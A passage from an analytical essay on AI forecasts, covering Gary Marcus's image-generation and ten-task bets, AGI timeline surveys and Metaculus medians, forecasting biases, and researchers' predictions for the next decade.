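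A steady rate of small errors would account for most of this. Suppose the model attaches each attribute or relation correctly 90% of the time, the prompts in the bet contain about four each, and Marcus's prompt contains about ten. The chance of five correct pictures in a row on the bet is then (0.9⁴)⁵, or 12%, and the chance of four failures in a row on Marcus's prompt is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁴, or 18%. Neither result would be very surprising. But at that rate a typical picture for Marcus would have one error, and his first had three, so unusual parts such as a missing arm are probably harder than average.

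The disagreement is partly about what "mastery" means. Alexander compares the failures to those of a person who hears a long description once and then draws it from memory. He expects models to overcome them by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt in between. Marcus thinks the limits are inherent in language models, and predicted that counterexamples as simple as his would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

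An image model has now drawn one of Marcus's favourite examples, a horse riding an astronaut. When Marcus, in *Image generation*, asked Google's Imagen 4 for this picture in June 2025, it got none right in four attempts. In April 2026 Willison (2026) reproduced a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. However, the example had been famous since 2022, so Marcus's point about public prompts applies to it as well. Testing his forecast will require new prompts, and the forecast has a year left to run.

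### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks the bet covers. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least about 91% sure of winning.

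A panel of judges will decide what is feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The evidence is patchy. Marcus predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged at the end of that year that AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do any four of the ten, so Marcus's forecast counts as correct. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number solved at "approximately zero" on 2 September, before GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games and before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

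| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably possible |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear, since it requires reliability as well as style |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong results on small games, less certain for complex ones |
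| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear, though software can check that a case exists |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Long programs are feasible, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
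| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Serious candidates in mathematics, if the judges count it as science |
| Turn proofs from 20 mathematical papers into a form that software can check, with no failures | Probably close |

In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game and found that AI had trouble learning from its own attempts. The models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 came out later. For fiction, *hurtling through 2026* requires AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired game written by a person. This is a lower bar than a Pulitzer, but when two leading models were asked to score the forecast in mid-2026, both scored it as clearly unmet.

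If the book and the screenplay both fail, Brundage needs all eight of the others. Even if each had an independent 95% chance, he would win only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Metaculus users also put the chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 at 99%, so they doubted the combination and the date more than the individual abilities.

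The bet is also a weak test of whether systems learn structured representations. The film, novel and video game tasks all require keeping track of who did what to whom, but an AI system could do that and Brundage could still lose on literary merit. The terms allow any kind of AI system, so if a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the money even though he recommends hybrids.

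### What surveys ask

Two surveys seem to contradict each other. In a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. On Metaculus, Barnett asked *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and by November 2025 the median forecast from 267 users was a 95% chance that it would be.

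Both groups could be right, because a new kind of neural network, such as LeCun's design, would be deep learning without being a scaled-up version of current methods. A hybrid might also count as "based on" deep learning if the network handled most of the task. Neither survey covered what goes on inside the network or whether people supplied symbolic parts, so the results don't separate the three readings of the claim. The mean answer to Barnett's question was 85%, ten points below the median, so a minority gave much lower numbers.

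Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary even more. In autumn 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming that it happens this century. The word "every" probably explains some of the gap, since slow progress in a single occupation would delay the date. The panel also answered before that autumn's results in games and mathematics.

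The Metaculus median implies that AGI will probably exist before 2031, while the institute's median implies that it probably won't exist by the end of 2036. Deep learning systems could learn structured representations long before either median date.

### Why the claim is hard to score

Whether a forecast of AGI has come true depends on whose definition is used. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered himself "70 to 80% there" in 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

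Forecasters also push their dates back. Marcus points out that Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Each deadline was about a year and a half away when he set it, and he did not mention in the second forecast that the first had failed.

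Sceptics, by contrast, can state their view so broadly that almost any result confirms it. Marcus counts both a network's failure at the Tower of Hanoi and Astra's success with symbolic notes as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. In January 2026 he wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that LeCun had a mental block against symbolic AI and that LeCun's new approach would probably fall short. Later that month he cited LeCun's move to a company working on reasoning as vindication of the neurosymbolic approach. Both judgements may be fair, but together they leave little LeCun could have done that would count against Marcus's view.

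Optimists also select evidence that favors their view. Alexander writes that every time people have named something AI cannot do without "real understanding", better pattern-matching has done it. But he counts only the challenges that AI has met, and so leaves out his own prompt with the fox and the newspaper, which has failed so far.

Collections of forecasts have a bias as well. Taylor found that most of the predictions she had gathered about 2025 were too optimistic, and noted that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. Other forecasts underestimated progress. Taylor marked herself wrong for predicting in 2023 that models in 2025 would still fail at puzzles similar to one of hers, which asked for a 20-word sequence with particular repetitions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected METR's time horizons to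 double about every 170 days, but METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

Forecasting each ability that AGI needs separately would help show which one turned out to be the obstacle. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, and in the same interview named hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the things that models lacked. If a forecaster gives each of five missing abilities an 80% chance of arriving within five years and treats them as independent, the chance of having all five is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. The abilities are surely connected, so the true figure would be higher.

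### Forecasts for the next decade

Recent forecasts by well-known researchers are mostly about AGI or the future of language models. Taylor's 2025 collection includes several with target dates in or near 2031–2036.

| Forecaster | Forecast made in 2025 | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, including the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, in three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, co-founder of OpenAI | The remaining problems in building AGI are difficult but solvable, and will take about a decade | About 2035 |
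| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years | 2030–2045 |
| Richard Sutton | Language models will not represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade | 2035 |
| Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI | No new trends by 2035 beyond transformer language models, scaling, reasoning and more kinds of input | 2035 |

Sutton and McGrew come closest to addressing what kind of system will succeed, and they disagree. Sutton will be right if a different kind of learning system leads the field in 2035, and McGrew will be right if the leading systems are still transformers trained on text and then taught to reason. Either result would be compatible with the unaided reading, because neither man expects people to supply the symbolic parts.

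LeCun's position has no date. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter *Transformer*, quotes him as saying that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. He could be right even if deep learning produces human-level AI by another route, as he hopes it will. In his dated prediction in Taylor's list, Chollet suggested that the AI investment bubble might burst in 2026. His plans for ARC-AGI-4 are more informative, since they show that he now looks to invention for the gap between people and machines.

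In 2026 Marcus repeated an outlook he had first published the year before. He expects language models to be useful for at least the next decade, but not to lead directly to the kind of AGI that could transform society for the good. He adds that deep learning as a whole is not dead, and that other versions of it, especially those that "play nicer with symbols", may eventually thrive. His outlook therefore allows for the possibility that networks will learn structured representations by themselves. He doubts that LeCun's networks will do so, because he thinks a model of the world must contain explicit knowledge of time, space, causes, people and objects that a program can look up directly. The representational reading does not require knowledge in that explicit form.
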